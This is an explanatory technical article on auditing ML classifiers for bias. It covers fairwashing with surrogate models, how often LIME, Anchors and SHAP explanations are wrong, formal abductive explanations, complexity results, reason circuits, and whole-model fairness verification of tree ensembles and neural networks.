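Testing a surrogate on new people may not reveal fairwashing. In the 2019 experiments, agreement with the original model tended to be slightly lower on new data. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that fairwashed explanations can also work for people outside the group they were built for, and even for other models. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice, and proposed measuring the risk by computing how much the unfairness of accurate surrogates can vary.

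A company can still mislead an auditor who uses formal explanation by supplying the wrong formula, but the substitution is easier to expose than it is with a surrogate. A surrogate only approximates the deployed model, so a few disagreements between the two don't prove that the company cheated. A formula for a solver should match the deployed model exactly, so the auditor can reject it after a single disagreement. Even when the formula matches, the company can choose the most favourable of several explanations, as a bank does in an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023).

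### How often heuristic explanations are wrong

Heuristic explanations can mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used a solver to check such explanations. They illustrate this with a model that classifies animals. According to the heuristic method Anchors, the model classified a pit viper as a reptile because the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the dataset also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A correct explanation needs six facts, including that the animal has a tail and no legs.

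For the main experiment, the researchers trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class, and explained the decision for every distinct record. LIME requires the number of features to return as a setting, so they used the size of an abductive explanation they had already computed. They counted an explanation as wrong if the solver found any input that matched it but got a different class. The last two columns of the table show the average number of features in Anchors' explanations before and after the solver corrected them.

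| Dataset | Records | LIME wrong | Anchors wrong | Features, Anchors | Features, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Up to 20.6% of LIME's explanations and up to 1.7% of Anchors' contained features they did not need. The results for Lending were much better, probably because one or two features usually settle those decisions. On German Credit, Anchors left out most of the features needed for a guarantee. The percentages for missing features count any feature, not just protected ones, so they do not measure how often a heuristic explanation hides the role of gender or race. Still, they show that a feature's absence from such an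 explanation is weak evidence that it was unnecessary.

The test counts an explanation as wrong if it has a single exception anywhere. This is a stricter standard than either method is designed to meet, since LIME only estimates how important each feature is and Anchors allows exceptions. The exception may also be a combination of feature values that no real person could have. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) accepts this last criticism and reports that later work found fewer errors on average when it excluded combinations that, judging from the data, seemed impossible. He still considers the methods unsuitable where trust matters. He also mentions similar results for SHAP, which the 2019 experiment did not include.

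### The dispute over Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that SHAP's errors do not come only from estimating Shapley values, because the exact values are misleading too. Marques-Silva gives the example of a classifier with four yes/no features that returns 1 when x₄ = 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1, and returns 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), it returns 0. The values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ guarantee this decision whatever x₄ is, and no smaller set of features does, so {x₁, x₂, x₃} is the only abductive explanation. x₄ is irrelevant to the decision because it is not in that explanation.

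To calculate the Shapley value of x₄, we compare the classifier's average output before and after revealing that x₄ = 1, with all 16 inputs equally likely:

| Other features already revealed | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| Any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

x₄ comes first, second, third and last equally often across all orders, so its Shapley value is the mean of the four changes, 11/64 or about 0.17. The other three features get about −0.12 each, so x₄ has the largest score in absolute terms even though it is irrelevant. If x₄ were gender, an auditor might spend time on a decision that gender could not have affected.

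The opposite error is more serious for an audit. In another of Marques-Silva's four-feature examples, a feature belongs to an abductive explanation but has a Shapley value of 0. Revealing the feature raises the model's average output in some orders and lowers it in others, and the changes cancel out. If that feature were race, SHAP would give it no importance, even though changing race together with one other feature would overturn the decision.

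These functions are small and artificial, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in true/false functions with any number of variables. How much this matters varies between models. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares the scores on several datasets, and on one of them the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones.

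In the first example x₄ has a positive score and the decision is 0, so a defender of SHAP could say that x₄ counted against the decision and was outweighed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this reasoning because an irrelevant feature plays no role in changing the decision either. A better defence challenges Marques-Silva's assumption that a feature in no explanation should have no importance. x₄ affects the decision for other inputs, such as (1, 1, 0, 1), and its Shapley value correctly measures how much learning x₄ shifts the average over those inputs. On this view the mathematics is sound, and the mistake is to read the score as showing what could have changed one person's decision. The practical consequence for auditors is the same, because they usually want to know what could have changed that decision.

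Changing what Shapley's formula averages can correct the scores. A set of revealed features gets the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it does not. An irrelevant feature then always scores 0, because adding it can never turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one. A relevant feature always scores more than 0, because it completes at least one abductive explanation. In the first example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ get 1/3 each and x₄ gets 0. But a program must now establish whether many different sets of features are sufficient, which requires the same kind of proof as a formal explanation. The corrected score therefore loses SHAP's main advantage of working with any model that an auditor can run.

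### Heuristic explanations as leads

Heuristic methods can find discrimination when nobody has hidden it. Before Slack and colleagues wrapped their COMPAS model to hide its discrimination, LIME correctly gave all the weight to race. Ribeiro and colleagues ran Anchors on a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be arrested again. According to one of the resulting rules, the model predicted rearrest for unmarried Black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Because race and gender were prominent in the rules, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

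An auditor can follow up such a lead by changing the person's race in the record and running the model again. If the decision changes, it was biased, even though the lead came from an unreliable method. If it stays the same, race may still matter in combination with other features, or for other people. When a heuristic explanation doesn't mention race, the auditor has neither a lead nor proof that race was irrelevant. For models as small as the boosted trees above, a solver can check whether the features in the explanation guarantee the decision. This check took Ignatiev and colleagues between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

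## What can a formal explanation show about whether one decision was unfair?

A formal explanation can prove that a decision did not depend on a protected feature such as gender or race. One abductive explanation without protected features is enough, because the features it contains guarantee the decision whatever values the protected ones take. If an explanation includes a protected feature, the decision may still not have depended on it, because the same decision may have another explanation without one. But the explanation does prove that the classifier makes a biased decision about somebody. These results assume that every combination of feature values is possible. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* shows that they can fail when rules link the features.

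### When is a decision biased?

Darwiche and Hirth call the decision on a person's input v *biased* if changing only the person's protected features could change the decision. The fairness query checks for this bias, which may help or harm the person.

Ignatiev and colleagues call an abductive explanation *fair* if it contains no protected feature. They call a decision *existentially fair* if at least one of its abductive explanations is fair, and *universally fair* if all of them are. Every decision has at least one abductive explanation, so a universally fair decision is also existentially fair.

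Darwiche and Hirth proved a theorem that connects the two approaches: a decision is biased exactly when every abductive explanation of it contains a protected feature. In other words, "biased" means the same as "not existentially fair". The proof has two halves:

- Suppose that some explanation X contains no protected feature. Any input that differs from v only on protected features still agrees with v on X. Since X guarantees the decision, that input gets the same class, so the decision is not biased.
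- Suppose that the decision is not biased. Then every input that agrees with v on all the unprotected features gets the same class, so the unprotected features together are sufficient. Remove features from this set until no more can go. What remains is an abductive explanation with no protected feature.

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the theorem with a new admission rule:

(G ∧ E) ∨ (G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R)

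G and E again stand for a high GPA and a pass in the entrance exam. M means the applicant is male, and R means the applicant comes from a rich hometown. M and R are protected features. Every applicant needs a high GPA, and must also either have passed the exam, be male or come from a rich hometown.

Bob has a high GPA, failed the exam, is male, and comes from a rich hometown (G, ¬E, M, R). The rule admits him, and the decision has two abductive explanations, {G, M} and {G, R}. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. But changing either protected feature alone would not change the decision. If Bob were a woman, the rich hometown would still be enough for admission, and if he came from a poorer one, being male would be enough. Changing both gives the record of Nancy, another applicant in the example (G, ¬E, ¬M, ¬R), whom the rule refuses.

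An auditor would miss this bias by changing one protected feature at a time or by running separate checks for gender and hometown. If gender were the only protected feature, {G, R} would be a fair explanation and Bob's decision would count as unbiased. The same would be true of {G, M} if hometown were the only protected feature. The decision is biased only with respect to the two features together, so an auditor has to include every protected feature in the same check.

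Contrastive explanations show the bias more directly. Bob's are {G} and {M, R}, and the second contains only protected features. A decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation containing only protected features, because changing those features alone can overturn the decision.

### How one explanation can expose a biased classifier

A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. Darwiche and Hirth's other theorem is that a classifier is biased exactly when some decision has an abductive explanation that contains a protected feature. One direction follows from the theorem about decisions, because every explanation of a biased decision contains a protected feature. For the other direction, suppose that an explanation X of the decision about v contains at least one protected feature.

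1. Remove the protected features from X. Because X was minimal, the remaining features do not guarantee the decision.
2. Some input z therefore agrees with v on those remaining features but gets a different class.
3. Change z by giving the protected features in X the values they have in v, and call the result y. This input agrees with v on all of X, so it gets the same class as v.
4. The inputs y and z differ only on protected features but get different classes, so the decisions about both are biased.

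Both y and z can be people other than the one whose decision the auditor started with. Lisa has a high GPA, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown (G, E, ¬M, R). The rule admits her, and her explanations are {G, E} and {G, R}. Since {G, E} is fair, her decision is unbiased. But {G, R} contains a protected feature, so the classifier must be biased. Removing R leaves only {G}, which does not guarantee admission, because the rule refuses Nancy despite her high GPA. If Nancy had a rich hometown, her record would match that of Heather (G, ¬E, ¬M, R), whom the rule admits. The explanation of Lisa's decision therefore leads the auditor to two other applicants who differ only in whether their hometown is rich but get different decisions.

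The rule is small enough to sort all 16 possible applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Abductive explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High GPA, failed the exam | 4 | All contain M or R | Biased |
| High GPA, passed the exam, male or from a rich hometown | 3 | {G, E}, and at least one with M or R | Existentially fair only |
| High GPA, passed the exam, female, not from a rich hometown | 1 | {G, E} | Universally fair |
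| Low GPA, failed the exam, female, not from a rich hometown | 1 | {G} and {E, M, R} | Existentially fair only |
| Everyone else with a low GPA | 7 | {G} | Universally fair |

The classifier is biased, but eight of its sixteen decisions are universally fair. An auditor who saw every explanation of one of those eight would find no sign of the bias, so showing that one decision is fair does not show that the classifier is fair.

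### Existential or universal fairness?

Ignatiev and colleagues show that the two standards can conflict, using their loan example, in which the bank refuses anyone who is unemployed or a woman. When the bank refuses an unemployed woman, its decision has two correct explanations, {employment} and {gender}. The bank can cite the first to defend itself, and she can cite the second to accuse it. The decision is therefore existentially fair but not universally fair.

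The existential standard is attractive because it addresses what people usually ask about discrimination, whether the decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. Here the decision would have been the same. If a court ordered the bank to stop using gender, the applicant would still not get the loan.

A decision can also fail the universal standard even if it seems to wrong nobody. Lisa's admission fails because {G, R} is one of the explanations for it, although the university would admit anyone with her GPA and exam result.

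But the existential standard doesn't account for what would happen if the woman found a job. The bank would still refuse her, although it would lend to an unemployed man who found one. The two applicants have the same unprotected features and get the same decision, but their contrastive explanations differ. His is {employment}, while hers is {employment, gender}, so she would have to change both features to get the loan. Under the universal standard, his refusal is fair because {employment} is its only explanation, but hers is unfair.

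The case for the universal standard is therefore strongest when people can apply again or rely on an explanation to decide what to change. Even then, her complaint is about the rule, because gender did not change the outcome of this application, though it would change the outcome of her next one. The existential standard is better for judging a single outcome. A failure of universal fairness is better treated as strong evidence about the classifier, because it proves that some other decision is biased. The proof here leads to an employed woman, whom the bank refuses, and an employed man, whom it accepts.

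Neither standard covers every way a decision can be unfair. A universally fair decision may still depend on a proxy, an unprotected feature from which a protected one can be inferred.

### What an auditor can conclude from one explanation

People who ask for an explanation usually get only one. If it is a proven abductive explanation, the two theorems determine what follows from it:

| The explanation contains | The decision is | The classifier is |
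|---|---|---|
| No protected feature | Unbiased | Possibly biased |
| A protected feature | Possibly biased | Biased |

Darwiche and Hirth give an example that covers these possibilities. It is an admission rule with five features, of which only a rich hometown (R) is protected:

[E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W)

F again means that this is a first application, and W that the applicant has work experience. The rule favours first-time applicants who passed the exam, but it gives people from rich hometowns other ways in. It admits all three of the applicants in the example, each of whom passed the exam, has a high GPA and has worked:

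| Applicant | First application? | Rich hometown? | Explanations | Explanations with R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | No | Yes | 4 | 4 | Biased |
| Robin | Yes | Yes | 5 | 3 | Existentially fair only |
| April | Yes | No | 2 | 0 | Universally fair |

The explanation {E, G, R}, which applies to both Scott and Robin, proves to an auditor that the classifier is biased, but not whether an applicant's hometown changed the decision. The rule would have refused Scott if he came from somewhere poorer. Robin would have been admitted regardless of hometown, because {E, F, G} also guarantees Robin's admission. An auditor who saw only April's explanations would have no reason to suspect the rule.

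The organisation that runs the classifier can influence which explanation the auditor sees, because the result of the deletion algorithm depends on the order of the features. If the algorithm frees the protected features first, it finds a fair explanation whenever one exists. In the loan example, freeing gender first gives {employment}, and freeing employment first gives {gender}. A bank that always starts with the protected features can therefore produce a fair explanation for every unbiased decision. Each of these explanations correctly shows that the decision was unbiased, but an auditor who sees only these explanations misses evidence that the classifier is biased.

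An auditor who frees the protected features last won't always find that evidence. Bob's rule refuses the woman who has a low GPA, failed the exam and does not come from a rich hometown, and the explanations for her refusal are {G} and {E, M, R}. Even with both protected features left until last, the algorithm returns {E, M, R}, which exposes the bias, only if it frees G before E. Otherwise it returns {G}. With many features, an auditor might have to try a large number of orders.

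### How hard are the two checks?

The fairness query alone settles whether a decision is biased. If the decision is biased, the solver returns a changed record that proves it, such as Nancy's record in Bob's case. Anyone can confirm the result by running the classifier on that record.

This places the existential check in the complexity class *co-NP*. A yes/no question is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The class *NP* is the same with "yes" in place of "no". Here the question is whether the decision is existentially fair, and the changed record is the short proof that it is not. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the check is in co-NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. Finding the record can take a long time if there are many protected features,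 but often there are few. With two recorded values for gender and six for race, there are 12 combinations, so an auditor can run the classifier on the other 11 without a solver.

Universal fairness is harder to check. An auditor could prove that a decision fails the standard by producing an explanation with a protected feature in it, but checking this proof means establishing that the explanation guarantees the decision for every input it covers. That is a co-NP problem in itself. Ignatiev and colleagues write the condition for a decision of class c as

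∀X, ∀x″ ∃x′: κ(x′) ≠ c ∨ κ(x″) = c

where X is any set of features, x″ is any input that agrees with v on the unprotected features in X, and x′ is an input that agrees with v on all of X. If κ(x′) ≠ c, then X is not sufficient and does not matter. Otherwise x″ must get class c. The formula therefore requires that every sufficient set remain sufficient when its protected features are removed.

The class *Π₂ᴾ* consists of questions of the form "for every A, is there a B that passes a quick test?" It contains co-NP, whose questions have only the "for every" part, and computer scientists generally believe it also contains harder problems. A SAT solver can answer a co-NP question with one query but may need many for a question in Π₂ᴾ.

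Ignatiev and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that checking universal fairness is as hard as any problem in Π₂ᴾ. A result reported by Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, supports this. They study whether a given feature belongs to any explanation of a decision, and when there is only one protected feature, the decision is universally fair exactly when the answer is no. For classifiers written as an "or" of "ands", like Bob's rule, earlier work had shown that this question is as hard as the conjecture requires. Combined with the upper limit that Ignatiev and colleagues proved, this confirms the conjecture in general, although the check is easier for some kinds of classifier:

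| Classifier | Is at least one explanation fair? | Are all explanations fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier | Polynomial time | As hard as any problem in co-NP |
| Random forest, boosted trees or neural network | In co-NP | In Π₂ᴾ |

A classifier is *monotonic* if raising a feature's value never lowers the class. Bob's rule is monotonic if "yes" counts as higher than "no", since none of the four features can hurt an applicant. For such a classifier, the existential check takes two runs, one with all the protected features at their lowest values and one with them all at their highest. The unprotected features stay the same. If both runs give the same class, so does every combination in between. For Bob, the lowest values lead to refusal and the highest to admission, so the decision is biased.

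Huang and colleagues check universal fairness for a monotonic classifier by using a solver to propose sets of features that include the protected feature. If a set guarantees the decision but no longer does once the protected feature is removed, every explanation inside that set must contain the feature. For example, Lisa's values for G, M and R together guarantee her admission, but her values for G and M alone do not. R therefore belongs to at least one of her explanations, and the program can establish this without finding the explanation itself. When a proposed set fails the test, the program excludes it and some related sets before trying again.

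Checking whether all of a classifier's decisions are universally fair can be easier than checking one of them. By the theorem about classifiers, all the decisions are universally fair exactly when none is biased. A single pair of people such as Nancy and Heather therefore proves that the classifier fails, and anyone can verify this by running the classifier twice, so the check is in co-NP. The pair does not show whether April's or any other particular decision is universally fair. To determine that, the solver has to look for an unfair explanation made up of that person's own feature values.

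### Reason circuits

An auditor could answer all these questions about a decision by listing its explanations, but there may be too many explanations to list. Suppose a rule admits anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria. The decision to admit an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 abductive explanations, one for each way of choosing 10 criteria. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) concludes that listing explanations is impractical in general because their number can grow exponentially.

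An incomplete list of explanations can be misleading. *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) gives the example of the classifier (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) and an input for which X, Y and Z are all true. The decision's explanations are {X, Z} and {X, Y}. The second is not a term in the formula, and some algorithms miss it, including the one that Shih and colleagues used in 2018. If Z is the protected feature, an auditor who sees only {X, Z} may wrongly conclude that the decision is biased. If Y is the protected feature, the same omission hides the evidence that the classifier is biased.

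Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing explanations by building a *reason circuit*, a compact form of the complete reason for the decision. They start with the classifier in the form of a circuit that tests one feature at a time. For Bob's rule, such a circuit is

G ∧ [E ∨ (¬E ∧ (M ∨ (¬M ∧ R)))]

Each test of a feature X has the form (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), where μ is what else the classifier requires if X is true and ν is what it requires if X is false. Two operations turn the circuit into a reason circuit:

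1. Add μ ∧ ν as a third option to every test. This covers the cases in which the value of X does not matter. It leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, because whenever μ and ν are both true, one of the original options is true as well.
2. Replace every condition that is false of the person with 0, which stands for "false".

For Lisa, the result simplifies to G ∧ (E ∨ R), which combines her explanations {G, E} and {G, R}. Without the added options, it would have been only G ∧ E, and the evidence against the classifier would have disappeared. For Bob, the result is G ∧ (M ∨ R). (These are positive decisions. To explain a refusal, the method starts from a circuit that is true when the classifier refuses.)

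Bias is easy to test with a reason circuit because the circuit contains only conditions that are true of the person. The test replaces the conditions on unprotected features with 1, for "true", and those on protected features with 0. If the circuit's value is then 1, the unprotected features are enough to guarantee the decision, so the decision is unbiased. Lisa's circuit becomes 1 ∧ (1 ∨ 0), which is 1. Bob's becomes 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 0), which is 0, so the decision about him is biased. Building the reason circuit and testing it both take time proportional to the size of the original circuit, however many explanations there are.

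The reason circuit can also reveal a biased classifier. If setting a protected feature to true and then to false gives two formulas that are not equivalent, some explanation contains that feature, and the classifier is biased. Setting R to true in Lisa's circuit leaves G, and setting it to false leaves G ∧ E, so her circuit shows that the classifier is biased. Checking whether the feature appears in the circuit is not enough, because R appears in April's reason circuit before it is fully simplified, although none of her explanations contains it.

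Comparing the two formulas can take much longer than testing for a biased decision. Huang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a feature belongs to at least one explanation is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even for a restricted type of the circuits that Darwiche and Hirth start from. A reason circuit therefore makes existential fairness quick to check, but not universal fairness in general. The method also requires converting the classifier into a suitable circuit, which can be exponentially large. This effort is most worthwhile when an auditor has many questions about the same classifier.

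## Can a whole model be shown to be fair?

A solver can prove that a whole model satisfies fairness through unawareness, meaning that changing only protected features never changes a decision. Ordinary models rarely pass this test, and failing it doesn't show how widespread the bias is, since one biased decision is enough to fail. Several methods therefore describe which people a biased model could affect. Group fairness, which compares rates across groups, depends on who applies as well as on the model, so a proof about the model alone can't establish it. The evidence comes from tabular data, small tree ensembles and neural networks with at most 318 neurons.

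### One query for the whole model

The fairness query for one decision keeps the person's unprotected features fixed. To check a whole model, the solver can choose these as well. Write an input as (x, y), where x holds the unprotected values and y the protected ones. Ignatiev and colleagues ask the solver whether

∃x, y₁, y₂: κ(x, y₁) ≠ κ(x, y₂)

or, in words, whether two inputs that differ only in protected features get different classes. The formula contains two copies of the model with the same unprotected inputs. If the solver finds values that satisfy it, they describe two people whose decisions are biased. If the solver proves that there are no such values, none of the model's possible decisions is biased, and no explanation of any of them contains a protected feature.

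An auditor can test several protected features one at a time, because a model that passes a separate test for each feature also passes the test for all of them together. If a model fails the combined test, it gives different classes to two inputs (x, y₁) and (x, y₂) that differ only in protected features. When the auditor changes y₁ into y₂ one feature at a time, the class must change at some step. The inputs just before and after that step differ in only one protected feature, so the model fails the test for that feature.

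Bob would still be admitted if either his gender or his hometown changed, but not if both did, so a check of his decision alone has to allow both changes at once. A check of the whole model can find the bias by testing hometown alone, because it also covers Heather, who differs from Bob only in gender, and Nancy, who differs from Heather only in hometown. The rule admits Heather and refuses Nancy. This argument requires every intermediate record to be possible, which may not be true if, for example, a dataset spreads race over several yes/no columns.

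### The 2020 experiment

Ignatiev and colleagues ran this test on boosted tree models with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. They used the COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Ricci datasets. Ricci has 118 records from a US Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters. For each dataset they trained ten models, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time, and tested every model separately for each protected feature.

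| Dataset | Protected features | Yes/no features after encoding | Tests | Passed | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Sex, five race columns | 46 | 60 | 2 | 0.56 s | 3.4 s |
| Adult | Race, sex | 65 | 20 | 0 | 12.2 s | 63.8 s |
| German Credit | Sex, age | 1,073 | 20 | 0 | 87.1 s | 1,062 s |
| Ricci | Race | 235 | 10 | 0 | 0.36 s | 0.43 s |

Only 2 of the 110 tests found a model fair, both for the COMPAS column that records race as "Other". In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues count these as two fair models out of 40, but each passed for only one of its six protected features.

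The 108 failures are less serious than they sound, because a single pair of inputs is enough for a failure, and that pair may describe people who could not exist. Ignatiev and colleagues also trained the models in the ordinary way, with the protected features among the inputs and nothing to discourage their use. The experiment is more useful as a test of the method, which took seconds in most cases and almost 18 minutes in the slowest.

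### Bias in the training data

Anyone can make a model fair in this sense by removing the protected features from its inputs, since the model then can't use them. But this may reduce accuracy on the training data. The data test of Ignatiev and colleagues counts a dataset as biased when two records with the same unprotected features differ in both a protected feature and the outcome. No fair model can reproduce every outcome in a biased dataset. If the dataset is unbiased and has no contradictory records, a fair model can still fit every record, because removing the protected features creates no contradictions.

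To avoid comparing every pair of records, which would be slow for a large dataset, the algorithm groups records that agree on all unprotected features. For each group, it lists the outcomes and the combinations of protected values, and it reports bias if any group has more than one of each. Such a group must contain a pair of the kind the definition requires. It has at least two records with different protected values. If their outcomes differ, they are such a pair. If their outcomes are the same, some third record has another outcome, and its protected values must differ from those of at least one of the two, so it forms such a pair with that record. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of records.

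The algorithm found the COMPAS and Adult datasets biased with respect to every protected feature, and the German Credit and Ricci datasets unbiased. Yet the models trained on German Credit and Ricci failed all 30 fairness tests. Nothing in the records required those models to depend on sex, age or race, so the dependence came from the training method.

A toy dataset from Ignatiev and colleagues shows how this happens. It records whether five students enjoyed a hike, and gender happens to match the answer every time. Two standard software packages each produced a decision tree that tests only gender. But the rule "sunny and no classes that day" fits the five records equally well without using gender.

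The dataset test also has weaknesses. Suppose four students have the same unprotected features, and one man and one woman enjoyed the hike while the other man and the other woman did not. Men and women have identical results, but the algorithm reports bias because it can pair the man who enjoyed the hike with the woman who did not. The test can also miss bias, and this error is easier to exploit. If a bank adds each client's account number to the data as an unprotected feature, no two records match on all unprotected features, so any dataset counts as unbiased. Even without this trick, a small dataset with many features may contain few matching records. German Credit has 1,000 records and 1,073 yes/no features, and Ricci has 118 records and 235 features, so their good results may partly reflect a lack of comparable people.

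Ignatiev and colleagues defend their definition with a uniqueness theorem. Apart from trivial tests, theirs is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The result does not depend on how the data encode features and outcomes.
- Data in which everyone has the same protected values never count as biased.
- Removing an unprotected feature never makes biased data count as unbiased.
- Two records are always enough to prove bias.

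Ignatiev and colleagues also prove that no test can both meet these conditions and be unaffected by irrelevant features such as account numbers. The uniqueness theorem depends heavily on the fourth condition, which rules out every measure based on rates, because two records cannot show that a bank approves one group less often than another. The theorem is therefore not an argument against group fairness, and they accept that other definitions are possible without that condition.

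### A formula for every biased decision

For a classifier written as a logical formula, an auditor can calculate exactly which decisions are biased. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, start from a formula Δ that is true of everyone the classifier accepts. If R is the only protected feature, they define

∀R·Δ = (Δ with R set to true) ∧ (Δ with R set to false)

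which is true of the people whom the classifier accepts whatever their value of R. The biased acceptances are then everyone else whom it accepts:

Δ ∧ ¬(∀R·Δ)

Replacing Δ with ¬Δ in the same construction gives the biased refusals. If there are several protected features, the auditor repeats the first operation for each one.

Darwiche and Marquis apply this to the five-feature admission rule from the previous section, the one that admits Scott, Robin and April. Written as an "and" of "ors", the rule is

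(E ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ R) ∧ (E ∨ W) ∧ (F ∨ R) ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

In this form, finding ∀R·Δ only requires deleting R from each bracket. What remains simplifies to E ∧ F ∧ (G ∨ W), so hometown makes no difference to first-time applicants who passed the exam and have either a high GPA or work experience. The biased admissions are the others:

R ∧ [(E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (¬E ∧ G ∧ W)]

Six of the 32 possible applicants fit this description, all from rich hometowns. Four passed the exam and have applied before, and two failed the exam but have a high GPA and work experience. Each of the six has a counterpart from a poorer hometown whom the rule refuses, so 12 of the 32 decisions are biased.

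An auditor can learn more from the formula by adding conditions to it. For example, adding ¬E leaves ¬E ∧ G ∧ R ∧ W. Among applicants who failed the exam, the university therefore admits some only because of their hometown, and all of them have a high GPA and work experience.

The deletion step takes time proportional to the length of the formula, but it works only if the formula is an "and" of "ors". To describe both acceptances and refusals in this way, the auditor needs both Δ and ¬Δ in that form, and the conversion can make a formula exponentially longer.

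### Readable guarantees for tree ensembles

Calzavara and colleagues describe the people for whom a model is provably fair. Their method applies to ensembles of decision trees with numerical or categorical features.

It begins with an existing analysis that produces a list of boxes, each of which limits some features to a range. Together the boxes contain every input whose class could change if only protected features changed. They may also contain some inputs for which the decision is fair. The method then looks for short conditions that keep an input out of every box. Suppose that there are two features and two boxes:

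- Box 1: 1 < x₁ ≤ 5 and 3 < x₂ ≤ 8
- Box 2: 4 < x₁ ≤ 7 and 2 < x₂ ≤ 6

In the first round, the program tries conditions on one feature. Four of them avoid both boxes: x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8. The condition x₁ > 5 avoids only box 1, and x₂ > 6 avoids only box 2. In the second round, the program combines conditions like these last two, and "x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6" avoids both boxes. Each further round allows one more condition per rule. A user can stop the program at any time, because every rule found so far is already a proof. If the program runs to the end, the rules cover everything outside the boxes.

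Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on random forests with 5 to 13 trees, treating sex as the protected feature. Besides Adult and German Credit they used Health, a set of 166,842 patient records for predicting mortality. They applied the rules to real records held back for testing and to 100,000 artificial records with randomly chosen values. The table gives the results for the largest forests, with 13 trees of depth 6, after six rounds:

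| Dataset | Accuracy | Real records without a fairness proof | Random records without a fairness proof | Time to find the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84% | 0.6% | 23.5% | About 30 minutes |
| German Credit | 73% | 41.5% | 57.1% | About 5 minutes |
| Health | 81% | 2.0% | 25.9% | 13 seconds |

A yes-or-no test would hide these differences. For the Adult forest, sex could have changed the decision for at most 0.6% of the real people in the test data. For German Credit, the share without a proof is 41.5%. This is also an upper limit, and a seventh round reduced it to 37.5%. The share without a proof is much higher for random records, which suggests that many of the inputs that could cause a model to fail a solver's test are unlike any real applicant.

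The rules are short enough for people to read. The most widely applicable rule for German Credit is that sex cannot affect the predicted credit risk of anyone who has no checking account, has savings on record and has no other instalment plans. Another covers people who have a critical credit history, no checking account and no other instalment plans, and who ask to borrow less than about 7,500 Deutschmarks. Ten rules covered around 90% of the real records in Adult and Health. For German Credit, 20 rules covered about 80% of the records outside the boxes.

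A rule of this kind guarantees only that sex doesn't affect the decision. Unlike an abductive explanation, it doesn't guarantee a particular class, so two people who satisfy the same rule can get different decisions.

The main limit is model size, because the time to find the rules grows exponentially with the number and depth of the trees. Thirteen trees are few compared with the number in the boosted ensembles of the 2020 experiment.

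### Neural networks and learned rules

In principle, a solver can run the same whole-model query on a neural network. In many networks, each neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has two modes. The query contains two copies of the network, so with 100 neurons in each copy there are up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of modes. A proof has to rule out all of them, although solvers can usually dismiss many at once. Calzavara and colleagues cite several methods for verifying or training fair neural networks, published between 2020 and 2022.

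*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by learning from samples instead of proving anything. Its tool, Remi, copies each record in a set and changes the protected feature in the copy. It runs the model on both versions and labels the pair "fair" if the decisions agree and "unfair" if they don't. It then trains a decision tree to predict these labels. The branches that end in "unfair" become rules describing where the model discriminates. When the model is in use, a filter based on these rules sends matching cases to a human reviewer.

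Akash and colleagues first tried Remi on six short programs whose discrimination they could read in the code. In a program for predicting reoffending, a single rule (age 20 or under, with at most three earlier offences) covered all 206 people whose prediction changed when their sex was changed. In a hiring program, 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants would have got a different decision if their ethnicity had been different. Remi needed 97 rules to cover 98% of them, and the best single rule covered 13%. Using the rules as a filter cut the number of discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to 2, but also held back 2,670 applicants whose decisions were fair.

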